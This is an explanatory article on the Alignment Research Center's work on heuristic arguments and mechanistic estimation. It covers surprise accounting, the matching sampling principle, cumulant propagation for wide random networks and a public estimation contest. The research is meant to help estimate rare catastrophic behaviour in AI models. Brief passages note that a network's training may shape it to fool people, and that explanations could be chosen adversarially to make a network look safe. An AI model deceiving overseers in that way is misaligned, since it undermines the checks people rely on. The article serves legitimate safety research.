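Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator 3c₂ has the correct average but is not accurate for c₁, since (Y − 3c₂) × c₁ is 2c₁², which averages 2 rather than 0. The estimator leaves out the information in c₁, and adding 2c₁ makes it equal to Y. An estimator that is accurate for several predictors gives each of them the right weight. Linear regression, the standard statistical method for choosing such weights, always produces an estimator of this kind. It therefore seemed a promising way to combine several heuristic arguments into one estimate, provided a computer could find the weights in a reasonable time.

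ARC tested this on two problems. The first is to estimate the average product of n variables that follow a joint normal distribution, the several-variable form of the bell curve, with every mean equal to 0. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. For four variables it is

Cov₁₂Cov₃₄ + Cov₁₃Cov₂₄ + Cov₁₄Cov₂₃,

where Cov₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables. For 20 variables, the sum has more than 650 million terms. An argument can point to some of these terms and add them up. There are shortcuts that make this quick even for certain very large groups of terms.

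Two arguments are hard to combine when they cover some of the same terms. In the four-variable case, if one argument gives the sum of the first two terms and another gives the sum of the last two, adding the results counts the middle term twice. If the covariances are random and independent, the best linear combination adds two thirds of each result. In general, the weights depend on how many terms the arguments share. The paper proved that finding these weights exactly can be as hard as Boolean satisfiability, a problem with no known efficient solution. Estimating the overlap by sampling also fails in some cases, because the number of samples needed can grow exponentially. A method that does not use linear regression might still work, but ARC conjectures that no efficient method can combine such arguments accurately in every case.

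The second problem is estimating the permanent of a square grid of numbers. To compute the permanent, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries together, and add up the products for all such choices. For example, the grid with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has permanent 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8. For large grids, even a good approximation is impractical to compute, but the presumption of independence gives three quick estimates. For this grid, the estimate from the row totals alone is 9, as is the estimate from the column totals alone. The estimate from only the total of the whole grid is 10.125.

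A natural way to merge them is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the third. Here 9 × 9 / 10.125 gives exactly 8, because the second row of this grid is a multiple of the first. In most grids the result is only approximate. ARC considers this a reasonable estimator for grids with no negative entries, but it fails the accuracy test for every natural distribution of grids that ARC considered. When the entries are random normal numbers, linear regression instead adds the row and column estimates and subtracts a multiple of the third. This estimator passes the test, but it gives a negative answer for the grid with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), whose permanent is 0. ARC could accept a poor first estimate, but it found no natural way to correct this one once somebody had pointed out that the answer can't be negative.

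In the first problem, accurate combinations exist but may require too much computation, whereas in the second, the definition itself excludes a sensible estimator and favours an odd one. ARC therefore rejected accuracy as a way to formalise unpredictable errors, without settling on a replacement. It still regards linearity and respect for proofs as sound requirements, but it knows of estimators that satisfy both and behave unreasonably.

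### Do logic and statistics combine?

This difficulty might arise partly because no such general theory exists. Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, reached that view while working at ARC for about three months and described it in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* (2025). In his view, logic establishes what follows from what, while statistics describes the simple patterns that tend to appear when many unrelated things come together. Such patterns appear in number theory and elsewhere, but that doesn't imply that logic and statistics share a formalism, just as chemistry and information theory aren't one subject because both chemists and information theorists are interested in DNA.

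Vaintrob also objected, on more technical grounds, that the statement that part of a computation can be treated as random is itself a mathematical claim. Its truth depends on the computation, and no single presumption of independence is right for all computations. For example, the false argument that there are fewer than 5,000 twin primes is logically valid but uses the wrong random model, and neither logic nor the presumption of independence determines which model is right. Vaintrob sketched an argument that, under certain assumptions, adding heuristic arguments to any system of logic would give ordinary logic, perhaps with some extra axioms.

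Vaintrob later withdrew the general objection after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The reason was the no-coincidence principle, the belief that surprising facts about a computation have reasonably short explanations. If that is even roughly true, a complete list of such explanations would have to include both kinds of reasoning. One circuit might output 1 only if it finds a counterexample to a theorem, so explaining why it never does takes a proof. Another might have 100 output digits that behave like coin tosses, which explains why they are almost never all zero. Many explanations would need both kinds. Vaintrob now replies to the technical objection that mathematicians have developed useful methods specifically for equations in whole numbers, even though these can also encode any statement of logic.

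Vaintrob's change of mind was only partial. Vaintrob still expects a fully general theory to run into the limits of logic and cryptography, and considers the twin prime example a misleading introduction to what ARC wants to do with circuits and networks. Vaintrob advised ARC to work less on universal questions and more on particular systems with stated assumptions, and thought ARC was already moving in that direction.

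In 2024 ARC turned to describing the statistics of the values inside a network, and since 2025 it has concentrated on matching the accuracy of sampling. ARC reports fairly general methods for one family of problems, whose answer is the average of a random product. Researchers can compare an estimator's error and computation with those of sampling, so they no longer have to agree on what a reasonable estimator would do with every possible argument. But researchers learn little from such a test about misleading arguments. An estimator might beat sampling when its advice comes from an honest search for structure and still go badly wrong if someone chose the advice to make a network look safe.

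## When does an explanation count as good enough?

ARC has proposed two standards for judging a heuristic explanation. Surprise accounting, from 2024, measures in bits how much of a surprising fact remains unexplained and how much the explanation assumes. The matching sampling principle, from 2025, requires an estimator given the explanation to do at least as well as random testing.

### Surprise accounting

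In information theory, an event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits. A fair coin that lands heads has a surprise of 1 bit, and ten heads in a row have a surprise of 10 bits. ARC scores an explanation by adding two amounts of this kind:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first amount counts how often something in the explanation happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the fact would still seem to someone who accepted the explanation. The two amounts correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but both are in bits, so it makes sense to add them. A lower total is better. The total resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a score that statisticians use to penalise a model for each extra parameter.

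ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The circuit has two halves. Each half combines the same eight inputs into a single result through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates at various points. A final OR gate returns TRUE if either half does. The gates look random, but the circuit returns TRUE for every possible input.

There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. Without any explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each, so the surprise is 256 bits. The simplest explanation, that the final gate is an OR, takes 1 bit to specify because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate returns TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so the surprise of each output falls from 1 bit to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. That comes to 106.25 bits for all 256 outputs, and adding the 1 bit for the explanation gives a total of 107.25 bits.

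The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Every signal that enters a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, which makes 15 pairs if we include the two signals that enter the final gate. In the first layer, exactly one signal in each pair passes through a NOT gate, so the two signals are always opposite. In later layers, both signals pass through a NOT gate or neither does. If we still treat the AND and OR gates as random, the correlation between the halves starts at −1 and halves with each layer, reaching −1/8 at the final gate. Two signals that tend to differ are less likely to both be false, so the chance of TRUE rises from 75 to about 78.1 per cent. Noticing this pattern takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that.

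It becomes valuable once we notice that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Specifying this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. We can now see that the bottom half is the negation of the top half, because "not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Either a statement or its negation is always true, so the circuit has to return TRUE and no surprise remains.

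| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

ARC's general test for whether a better explanation could lower the total is to compare the total with the amount of selection that went into producing the fact. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC built this circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying it in negated form and joining the halves with an OR gate. Filling in the same layout at random would produce this pattern about once in 2²³ (about 8 million) attempts, which corresponds to 23 bits of selection and matches the explanation's total of 23. For a trained network, the equivalent figure would have to reflect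 everything that training did to the parameters, which is much harder to count.

Surprise accounting also applies to facts that a network has memorised. A table of every answer leaves nothing unexplained, but the table can take many bits to specify. For the circuit it would take 256 bits, no better than having no explanation. If the network's answers follow a rule, an explanation that uses the rule will usually have a lower total. If no such explanation exists, ARC considers the table good enough.

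The best explanation of this circuit is a proof, but an explanation doesn't have to be one. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random, ARC would not expect any explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

The bit counts are less objective than they look. We counted the final gate as 1 bit only because we assumed it was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. A trained network has no such list of alternatives, so its score would depend on the formal language of the explanation and on that language's defaults. The score also doesn't limit computing time or specify how accurate an estimate should be. ARC says that before 2025 it had no particular benchmark for deciding when its estimates were good enough.

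### Random sampling as the benchmark

The matching sampling principle uses sampling, the method that ARC wants to replace, as its benchmark. Let M be an architecture, meaning the layout of a network, and let θ be its parameters. Together they give a function M_θ that takes a string x of n binary digits and returns a number. In the safety application, M_θ includes the catastrophe detector. The input digits are random, but the first part of M_θ can be a generative model that turns them into, say, a picture of an animal for the rest of the network to classify.

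The estimator for this architecture is G_M. It receives the parameters θ, the explanation π and a tolerance ε. A smaller ε demands a more accurate answer but allows more time. In ARC's first version, the principle says that every architecture M has an estimator G_M, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε above 0:

- G_M takes at most a constant times 1/ε² times as long as one run of M_θ;
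- (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M_θ(x)];
- G_M is mechanistic.

E is again an average, here over random inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how widely the outputs spread around that average. The first two conditions describe what a sampler achieves. It runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, and the squared error is typically ε² times the variance. If ε is 0.01, the sampler makes 10,000 runs. If the network also returns 0 and 1 equally often, the variance is 1/4 and the typical error is half a percentage point.

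ARC limits the length of π for a practical reason: it wants to develop the explanation alongside the network and update both at similar speed. ARC also thinks the limit has no downside in principle, because ARC would consider it an outrageous coincidence for the amount of structure in an object to be much larger than the object itself.

This version is flawed because the explanation could consist of only the correct average, which the estimator would repeat. The answer would be exact and almost instant, but we would learn nothing about the network.

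ARC's repair is to ask many questions about the same network and to fix the explanation before choosing the question. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the string x. For a chatbot, c might represent the developer's instructions and x the user's message. The estimator has to estimate the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and the accuracy condition becomes

E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

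where E_c is an average over contexts, and E_x and Var_x are the average and variance over x within one context. If c has 100 binary digits, there are about 10³⁰ contexts, and an explanation the size of the network cannot list an answer for each. It has to contain something that helps with all of them.

ARC asks for accuracy on average over contexts c, rather than in every context, because M_θ might treat c as a computer program and run it on x. The explanation is fixed before anyone chooses the program, so it can't describe how the program works. But an estimator could then meet the condition while being badly wrong in a few rare contexts, which may be the dangerous ones, at least until ε becomes very small.

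Even so, the claim is very broad. Suppose M is a universal machine, which can run any program, and θ is a program that must stop after a million steps. The principle then implies that one estimator can handle every such program, given a suitable explanation of each. ARC notes that solving this case would solve the problem for every other architecture. In a variant, the program is the random context, so no explanation is available and the estimator would probably have to search for structure systematically by itself. ARC calls this variant "arguably bold".

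The principle is only that an explanation exists, so ARC has a second version in which a program must build the explanation while the network trains. Neither version requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true.

### What counts as mechanistic

The third condition matters most, because ordinary sampling already meets the other two on average. ARC loosely defines a mechanistic estimator as one that deduces the average from the structure of the network. Such an estimator finds the reason for the average, whereas sampling shows only that some reason must exist. Under this rule, as in the earlier example, a hundred outputs of 1 justify an estimate of only 100/2ⁿ unless the estimator is also given a reason for them.

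In its 2026 overview, ARC applies the same rule to anything the estimator builds for itself. For example, the estimator can deduce a description of the values in a network's fourth layer. But if two later neurons are correlated in 100 samples from that description, it can't assume they are correlated in general.

An example from number theory shows how strict this is. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes, and the Liouville function λ(i) is +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, so λ(12) = −1. The problem is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

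Suppose we factorise 1,000 of these numbers and get +1 for 520 and −1 for 480. A sampler divides the difference by 1,000 and estimates the average as 0.04. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values are unrelated, which gives an average of zero. The 1,000 known values change the total by 40 but leave the estimate for all the other numbers at zero. The new estimate of the average is therefore 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

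If the values behave like coin tosses, the true average will typically be about 1/2¹⁵, or 0.00003, in size. The mechanistic answer is wrong by about that much, while the sampler's typical error is about 0.03, a thousand times larger. But the presumption might be badly wrong, and sampling would reveal that while the mechanistic estimator would not.

Inferring from observed cases has its own risks. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya asked whether numbers with an odd count of prime factors make up at least half of the numbers up to any limit above 1. They do for every limit up to 906,150,256, but not for 906,150,257.

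Some values of λ are related. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i). An estimator given this argument may work out λ(2i) from λ(i) without factorising anything, because the argument explains the connection. The two values then cancel in the sum. By contrast, finding that 520 out of 1,000 numbers gave +1 is no reason to expect the same of the next thousand.

Mathematicians have now proved part of what the default estimate assumes. The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, is equivalent to the statement that the average of λ tends to zero. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a stronger statement about the Möbius function, a close relative of λ, namely that the sum of the function's values up to X grows hardly faster than the square root of X, much as a sum of coin tosses would. Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, in 17 million lines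 of code for the proof checker Lean. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct, as they explained in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

However, a sum can stay small even if its terms are related, so the proof does not establish independence. In 1965 Sarvadaman Chowla conjectured that products of λ at fixed distances, such as λ(n) × λ(n + 1), also average to zero. OpenAI has since proved this for pairs. Wang and Yi (2026), in *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture*, extended the result from the sign of λ to the count of prime factors. Lichtman (2026), in *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture*, showed that the average for pairs shrinks much faster than OpenAI's bound implied, and noted that the conjecture remains open for three or more numbers at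 a time.

ARC doesn't need the conjecture to be true. It argues that if the values are related in a way that makes the estimate inaccurate, someone could state the relation as a heuristic argument and give it to the estimator as advice.

A mechanistic estimator may also use random numbers. For example, it could pick the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it draws no conclusions about the others. This is a change from 2025, when ARC suggested checking whether a method used random sampling as a simple test of whether it was mechanistic, though it acknowledged that the test was not entirely correct.

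Facts about the outside world are an exception to the rule, and ARC accepts learning them from samples. Nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework, so it has to be measured. Training has shaped a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has shaped the world in that way unless someone has tampered with the data. For example, if a model's inputs follow a bell curve of known width but unknown mean, an estimator may use samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the average output from the model's structure.

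### Matching sampling and beating it

ARC's intuition is that a method that does not generalise from samples should do as well as one that does. This intuition comes from a circuit with 100 binary inputs and one binary output. A simple argument suggests that the circuit returns 1 half the time, but the true figure is about 49 per cent. Detecting this difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs.

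If all 2¹⁰⁰ outputs were independent coin tosses, their average would differ from one half by less than a trillionth. A gap of a percentage point must therefore have a cause, and ARC describes two. One is that different parts of the circuit use the same inputs, as in the earlier three-input circuit whose estimate was 47 per cent instead of 25. If the explanation includes the shared inputs, the estimator can correct its figure without running the circuit.

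The other possibility is that only the first 10 inputs affect the output. Then only 1,024 cases matter, and 1,024 coin tosses could easily give 49 per cent heads. The explanation identifies which inputs matter but does not include the figure of 49 per cent, which has no deeper cause. The estimator computes that figure exactly by running the circuit on all 1,024 cases, which takes about a tenth of the sampler's work.

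If there isn't enough time for that, the estimator checks as many cases as it can and assumes that the rest are evenly divided. When the 1,024 outputs are coin tosses, simple probability gives the typical error of each method:

| Runs of the circuit | Sampling | Mechanistic estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 percentage points | 1.5 |
| 512 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 |

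The advantage is smallest at 512 runs, when the estimator has checked half the cases. Once an explanation has described all of a network's structure, the rest is effectively random, and the only way to learn about it is to run the network. Knowing the structure helps only a little when the runs cover a substantial fraction of the random cases, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general.

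ARC hopes to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because it expects them to have a great deal of structure. Sampling does not benefit from structure, since its error depends only on the variance of the output and the number of runs. An estimator that matches sampling on the least structured networks should therefore beat it on the others. This inference is plausible, but it is not part of the principle, and an estimator could satisfy every condition without ever beating sampling by much.

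An estimator that only matches sampling would be nearly useless for rare catastrophes. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶. The variance is about 10⁻¹⁸, so this estimator meets the accuracy condition until the time allowed reaches 10¹⁸ runs of the network. The approach's appeal for safety therefore depends on ARC's hope of beating sampling, not on the conjecture it has written down.

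### Could the conjecture be wrong?

Nobody can say exactly which programs satisfy the third condition. ARC acknowledges that its statement is not fully formal for this reason, but says its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the statement to guide their work. Some cases are clear. One mechanistic method goes through a network layer by layer and represents the values in each layer by the best-fitting bell curve, which it calculates from the previous layer's curve. Averaging the outputs of random runs is not mechanistic. But an informal rule may not be enough to classify methods that nobody has invented yet.

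The full conjecture is also very hard to refute. A refutation would have to show that, for some architecture, no mechanistic estimator can do as well as sampling, and proving that would require knowing what all mechanistic estimators have in common. An individual failure would not be enough. If an estimator does worse than sampling after receiving an explanation, ARC's position is that the explanation must have left out some of the structure. This may well be true, but ARC could give the same answer to any such failure.

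ARC has outlined one possible way to make the idea of structure more precise, which is to equate it with compressibility. The explanation would be a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the original, much as a description of the Boolean circuit could give the top half and an instruction to negate it. The estimator would check that the shorter program worked and then analyse it as if it were random. This would replace a vague requirement with one that a computer can test, but ARC would first need an estimator that works without advice on every program that can't be compressed in this way.

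If researchers kept failing to find simple examples in which they fully understood how to turn structure into advice, that could still count as evidence against the conjecture. ARC's overview says it would be a "huge red flag."

Narrower claims are easier to test, because researchers only need to choose one architecture and one method that everybody accepts as mechanistic. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports one such test, in which a method that used no samples was substantially more efficient than sampling on wide networks with random parameters.

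## Does the method work on untrained networks?

ARC's method works well on untrained networks that are wide and have few layers, but at any given width it gets worse as layers are added, while sampling does not. Most of the evidence comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, which Wilson Wu, Victor Lecomte and four colleagues at ARC published in May 2026. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights and applies a fixed function to the results, where n is the network's width. The default function was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. Each ReLU step makes one hidden layer.

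Each input is a list of n independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard starting point for training. The estimator receives one set of weights and has to estimate the average of each output over all inputs. The average output over all possible weights is zero, so knowing how random networks behave on average would not help.

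The estimator receives no explanation π. ARC thinks a network with random weights has no structure for an explanation to describe, so the default assumptions should be enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so a method for trained networks has to work on random ones first.

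### One unit by hand

The method, cumulant propagation, follows the distribution of the numbers inside the network instead of following individual inputs. Take a single ReLU unit whose input z is standard normal. Half the time z is negative and the output is 0, so only the positive half of the bell curve contributes to the average:

E[ReLU(z)] = ∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The square of the output averages 1/2, because z² averages 1 and the positive half of the curve supplies half of that. The variance is therefore

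1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.

Both answers are exact and take a few operations. A sampler would need about 340,000 runs to reduce its typical error on the mean to 0.001.

### From layer to layer

The units in a real network depend on one another, so the estimator also has to track how their values vary together. It does this with cumulants, which are statistics that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants describe lopsidedness. A bell curve's cumulants are all zero from the third order up, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve. The estimator tracks cumulants up to some order K and, apart from one correction described below, treats the rest as zero.

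At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and all the other cumulants are 0. The first multiplication by a grid of weights is easy to follow. If a neuron adds up values X₁, …, Xₙ with weights W₁, …, Wₙ, its mean is the same weighted sum of their means. A second neuron with weights V₁, …, Vₙ has a covariance with the first of

Σⱼ Σₖ WⱼVₖ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ).

Third-order cumulants follow the same pattern with three weights in each term, and so on. This step adds no error of its own.

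ReLU is harder, because it bends the distribution. The estimator rewrites ReLU as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when z follows a bell curve. For a standard normal input, the sum begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

Every polynomial after the constant averages zero, so the constant is the mean that we calculated above. The other coefficients determine the covariance between two units. If both inputs are standard normal and have correlation ρ, the covariance of the outputs is

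0.25ρ + 0.080ρ² + 0.007ρ⁴ + …

With K = 2, the estimator keeps only the first term. It also adjusts the expansion to each neuron's own mean and variance, since few inputs after the first layer have mean 0. For higher K, a longer formula includes the third- and higher-order cumulants. The estimator repeats both steps for each remaining grid of weights, then returns the means at the output.

A ReLU can output 0 half the time, so the distribution of its outputs is nothing like a bell curve. But each neuron in the next layer adds up n such outputs, most of them only weakly related, and the sum of many weakly related numbers has a distribution close to a bell curve. This approximation improves as the network gets wider. Tracking more cumulants corrects the remaining error, but the amount of computation grows quickly. At width 256, a full table of covariances has about 65,000 entries, a table of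 third-order cumulants has 17 million, and a fourth-order table has 4.3 billion.

### A neuron paired with itself

The method described so far has a serious flaw in how it estimates variances. It truncates the covariance formula, which is harmless when ρ is small, and ρ is typically about 1/√n between two different neurons. But a variance is the covariance of a neuron with itself, so ρ is always 1 and the omitted terms are not negligible.

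| Pair of units | Correlation of inputs | First term only | Exact covariance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two typical neurons at width 256 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0159 | 2% |
| Two strongly related neurons | 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.180 | 16% |
| A neuron and itself | 1 | 0.250 | 0.341 | 27% |

The first row improves as the network gets wider, but the last row never does. The mistake then causes errors in the means. With weights of variance 2/n, a neuron in the next layer should have a variance of about 2 × 0.341 = 0.68, but the shortened formula gives 0.5. If that neuron's mean is 0, its average output after ReLU should be 0.329, but the estimator would give 0.282.

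Applying the Hermite expansion to powers of ReLU, as well as to ReLU itself, fixes this problem. For example, the square of ReLU averages 1/2 for a standard normal input, and subtracting the squared mean of ReLU gives the exact variance. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues call the resulting statistics power cumulants. The same method handles higher orders, such as a third-order cumulant that involves one neuron twice and another once. As a second correction, when K is odd, the estimator also tracks one number that summarises the next order up. With K = 1, it tracks the means and the average variance, because the mean of a ReLU output depends on how widely its input varies.

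When the team removed both corrections, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. ARC had already described cumulant propagation in 2022, but says it found these corrections because it later made beating sampling its goal.

### What ARC proved

For a fixed number of hidden layers, the best version of the method has a mean squared error of order ε² and takes time of order

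n/ε².

Sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach the same accuracy, because each of its 1/ε² runs takes about n² multiplications per layer. The method's advantage over sampling therefore grows in proportion to the width n.

Part of this advantage comes from storing the cumulants compactly. For K of 3 or more, a full table of order K has n^K entries, but the estimator can represent it exactly in a factorised form with about n^(K−1) numbers, which makes the calculation about n times faster. ARC proved the faster running time only for fairly precise estimates, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². For rougher estimates, the theorem guarantees only that the method matches sampling. It also requires that the error shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

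The proofs cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu, Lecomte and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs with more work. The error is also an average over random weights, so a few networks could have much larger errors, and the theorem does not apply to weights that somebody has chosen. The result leaves out constant factors, so it implies that the method does better once networks are wide enough but doesn't specify how wide.

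The number of layers matters a great deal here. The team conjectures that the mean squared error is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by up to eight when K = 3 and by up to sixteen when K = 4. The error of sampling does not grow with depth. ARC thinks that a method without samples could share this property, but nobody has found one. It is also unknown whether such a method can match sampling on a network of fixed width as the required error approaches zero.

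### Experiments at width 256

To see what happens at realistic sizes, the team tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and widths from 4 to 256. They obtained the true averages by sampling each network about 17 billion times, far more than any of their estimators' compute budgets allowed. They measured compute by counting arithmetic operations.

The method is exact for networks with a single hidden layer. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorised versions were about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers they were 10 to 100 times better, and the best versions beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With eight hidden layers they no longer had an advantage, and the K = 4 versions did worse than sampling. The error fell with width and rose with depth roughly as the formula above predicts. In narrow networks,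 tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse. Results were similar for GELU and tanh activations.

The team also compared their method with quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which still runs the network and averages the results but chooses inputs by a rule that spreads them evenly. It improved on random inputs by a factor of 1 to 10.

These comparisons would be less favourable if they measured running time. ARC's programs were often slower than sampling because they spend most of their time on steps that add little to the operation count. ARC did not seriously try to optimise them and expects that more engineering would fix the slowness.

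### Rare events and training

The experiment most relevant to ARC's purposes tested rare events. The team replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They used 205 random networks of width 256, with three ReLU layers before the threshold, and grouped them by this probability. They could have done N = 5,695 sampling runs with the same number of operations as the K = 3 estimator.

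A sampler with N runs, about 5,700 here, does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1/N. The K = 3 estimator had a relative error of less than 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N, around two in a million. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

The estimator can do this because it doesn't need samples in which the event occurs. Suppose it calculates that a neuron's input has mean 0 and standard deviation 2/3. The threshold is then 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, and a bell curve gives a probability of about 3.4 in a million. The third-order cumulants correct this for any skew. But this kind of rare event is relatively easy to estimate, because it only requires an ordinary quantity to be unusually large, and the tail of the distribution continues the pattern of the middle.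 Training might make a network behave differently on a few special inputs, but these networks haven't been trained.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, a program can also use them to train a network. The team did this with distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. Ordinary training estimates the student's error from samples at every step. The team instead estimated it from the weights of both networks and adjusted the student to reduce it. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training for a similar number of operations, possibly because a partly trained student is no longer a random network and the accuracy guarantees no longer apply.

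### Random products

ARC has used the same general approach on problems that have nothing to do with networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) considers quantities of the form

E[F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × … × F(cₖ, x)],

where the average runs over x, the function F is simple and c₁, …, cₖ are known values that somebody drew at random. Several well-known problems have this form.

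In one of them, x is a random direction in space, and each factor is 1 if x lies on the correct side of a random plane through the origin and 0 otherwise. The average is the fraction of directions on the correct side of all k planes, which is also the probability that k ReLU units in a one-layer network are all active. In another, x assigns true or false to each variable in a list, and each factor checks a random condition such as "a or b or not c". The average is the fraction of assignments that satisfy every condition. A third is the permanent of a random grid of 0s and 1s, up to a constant factor.

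Suppose, for example, that the conditions are "a or b or c" and "not a or d or e". Each is true for 7/8 of all assignments, so the presumption of independence gives 49/64, or 76.6 per cent, for both together. The true figure is 75 per cent, because the first condition is satisfied when a is true and the second when a is false. An estimator can correct for this by storing one fact, that a is true in 4/7 of the assignments that satisfy the first condition. The second condition fails only if a is true while d and e are false, which has probability 4/7 × 1/4 = 1/7 when the first condition holds. The estimate becomes 7/8 × 6/7 = 3/4, which is correct.

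With hundreds of conditions, it isn't feasible to keep track of everything about the remaining assignments. ARC's estimators therefore alternate between a deduction step, which multiplies in one more factor, and a projection step, which simplifies the resulting function of x to keep it manageable. Cumulant propagation has the same form. It computes the next layer's cumulants, then drops those that aren't worth the computation.

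The estimator has to discard part of the current function in each projection. The distribution of the remaining factors is known, so the estimator can calculate which features of the function will tend to affect the final average most. It treats functions as vectors, finds the directions in which the product of the remaining factors varies most, and keeps only the part of the current function that lies along them. ARC calls this mechanistic L² sketching, and has made the calculation fast enough only for problems with a lot of symmetry. The estimators roughly match or beat sampling for planes and logical conditions, ignoring logarithmic factors, but they are still behind for permanents of matrices of 0s and 1s.

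### A stronger conjecture fails

Results like these encouraged ARC to conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a small margin. To define the margin, we add up an estimator's squared error after one unit of computing time, two units, three units and so on. For sampling, the squared errors shrink like 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, so their sum is infinite. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the sum finite, which requires it to be faster than sampling by roughly a logarithmic factor.

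If this conjecture had been true, researchers might have been able to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with a purely mathematical target. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that several estimators reach this target, including ones for random logical formulas and for products of random tables of numbers. But an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to a central version of the conjecture, and ARC verified it in Lean, so the main conjecture is very likely false. Another weakness of the target is that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often reaches it without being mechanistic.

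ARC describes the counterexample as slight evidence against the matching sampling principle. It does not refute the principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling. It also makes ARC less likely to find a simple formal test for whether an estimator is mechanistic. The project took about a year of one person's work. ARC now considers it a strategic mistake, because AI systems would predictably soon have a good chance of solving such a well-defined problem.

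### An open contest

In late May 2026, ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to improve on its estimators for random networks, with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

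Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average of every neuron. AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its mean squared error on the last layer by the fraction of the computing budget it used, and lower scores are better. In the main rounds, any fraction below a tenth counted as a tenth, so that an inaccurate program could not win by using very little compute. The final ranking depends on a private re-run with new networks.

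| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The important difference between rounds is the ratio in the fourth column, because the conjectured error of cumulant propagation depends on it.

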